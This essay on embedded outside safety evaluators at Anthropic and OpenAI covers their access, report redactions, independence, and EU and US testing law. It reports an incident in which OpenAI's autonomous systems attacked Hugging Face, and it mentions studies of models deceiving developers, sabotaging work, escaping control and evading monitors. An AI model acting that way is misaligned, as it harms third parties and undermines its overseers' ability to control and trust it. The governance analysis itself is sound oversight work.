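Testing a finished model can't reveal everything that happened while the company was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before outsiders had a final version to test. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, concludes that outsiders need to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

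The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised something like this in September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

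| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it develops them | "Employee-like", for six evaluators |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Copies of the model from that run, and records of its behaviour |
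| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own tools |

The agreements have to settle the same questions as any red-teaming contract, and they do so unusually openly, though little of the work is red teaming of a released product's safeguards. Apollo will study whether red teaming can provoke a model into subverting its developers' controls, and METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring.

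OpenAI has most of the control over scope. METR sets its own priorities, but only within the training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Transluce, a non-profit research group, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff may ask for more access, that OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and that Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

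Critics had expected more from OpenAI's program. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under those conditions, an engineer who thinks a safeguard is weak might well keep quiet.

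OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's description of its own access supports that conclusion.

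### Who can redact or delay a report

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but the company can still remove a lot from them. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

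METR also had the right to say that this had happened, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing. Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White, head of the company's UK and Ireland business, refused to give the committee the full report. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

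Redactions are not always this extensive. Earlier in the year, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as essential to the arrangement.

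Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so its members could learn about a serious problem that the public never hears of. Transluce can also take disputes to this committee.

OpenAI also wants time to repair flaws before assessors publish them, a principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is ordinary coordinated disclosure and is reasonable if the delay has a limit.

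### Money and personal ties

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but it does accept access and free use of models. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to offer all its outside assessors payment that never depended on their results, and some declined it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

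Paying outside assessors the same fee whatever they find removes their most obvious incentive to please the company. But even unpaid assessors want to be invited back, because they can't do this work without access.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and argues that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic permits. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access.

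METR's record is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected the company to change the public version. It published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them. Its November findings also led to calls for new regulation, which a captive assessor would hardly have wanted. Neither example shows that METR could make Anthropic fix something the company preferred to leave alone, and Gyges seems to be right on that point.

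### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic gives two reasons for showing evidence to assessors instead of publishing it. Some of the information would help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason clearly applies to a working jailbreak. The redactions in METR's November report fall under the second, since Anthropic said the missing details could "accelerate other AI developers". Anyone who worries about AI advancing too fast also has a safety reason to withhold such details. But the redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors too, and an outsider can't tell which purpose mattered more.

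Confidential review works best when the reviewer sees everything. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR described the redactions in the public version and judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that private review is enough. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Assessors therefore rely heavily on judgement, which other researchers can't improve on without seeing the evidence behind it.

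This objection is weaker for jailbreaks. An independent tester can confirm that a particular attack worked in May and failed in June, and the public can reasonably rely on that finding without seeing the prompt. Whether the fix would withstand a different attack is again a matter of judgement, and Cotra's argument applies to that question.

### Legal duties in Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, providers can do this testing internally, without inviting outsiders.

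The duty to repair flaws is less specific. Providers must mitigate systemic risks. A universal jailbreak that yields help with biological weapons would probably create such a risk, but a minor flaw would not. Article 55 sets no deadline for repairing either. Providers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

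Providers must describe their internal or external adversarial testing in technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, but Article 55 does not require them to publish the results.

The code of practice for general-purpose models goes further, but companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk before release. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. They also commit to giving selected outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards.

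The code also bars signatories from retaliating against those evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain conditions. A signatory's disclosure policy may not let it block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding. It may delay publication longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's disclosure rules for ordinary security flaws have no comparable deadline. The code's duty to publish is weaker than its protections for evaluators who publish, since signatories must publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

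### Legal duties in the United States

The executive order of 2 June 2026, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies deal with cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic promised to participate and lists this promise with its own commitments on early access and sharing jailbreak information, which suggests that participation is voluntary. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge creates an expectation, but companies can abandon it much more easily than a statutory duty.

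California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing one, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require large developers to use outside evaluators. It only indirectly requires them to fix flaws, by making them follow their own safety frameworks.

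Congress had passed none of the main AI proposals by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, all of which would set up government evaluations and let officials block a dangerous model. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. If officials could block a release, developers could have a strong incentive to repair flaws beforehand, even without a separate duty to do so.

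### Fear of liability

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that liability discourages providers from acknowledging reports, because a document proving that staff knew about a flaw and did nothing would be very useful to someone suing the provider for negligence.

Ignoring reports is a risky way to avoid liability. The researcher has a dated copy of the message, and a court can ask what a careful company would have found out. If competitors accept reports and pay for them, a provider that refuses to read any could look careless. A record of a quick repair would also help a provider's defence. Providers probably have the strongest incentive to avoid written records of flaws they know about but can't repair cheaply. A legal duty to document tests, such as the one in Article 55, makes such records harder to avoid.

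Limiting liability might make providers more willing to record the problems they find, but it would also weaken one of their reasons to fix them. Anthropic lobbied from the start against SB 3444, a liability bill that OpenAI at first supported, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

### Security theatre and voluntary testing

The best-known criticism of public claims about red teaming is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues. They examined exercises in the AI industry and surveyed the research literature. The exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had and what decisions followed. Their purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on security theatre, meaning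 measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer.

Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors. Some testing does lead to changes. OpenAI, for example, took one day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The criticism applies better to a provider that announces that experts have tested its model but doesn't say what they were allowed to attack or what it changed as a result. Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer about each exercise, including questions on these points.

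One argument for voluntary cooperation is the access it has produced. Anthropic showed government testers its classifiers' scores, and OpenAI switched off account bans for them, though no law required either company to do so. Providers might share less if every finding automatically became public or could be used against them in court. But under a voluntary system, the companies with the weakest safeguards can decline to cooperate.

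The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies' safety practices. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index, a grade that means uneven testing and "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The grades were given before the assessors moved into Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. They also cover risk assessment as a whole, so they don't measure how quickly a company fixes a reported jailbreak.
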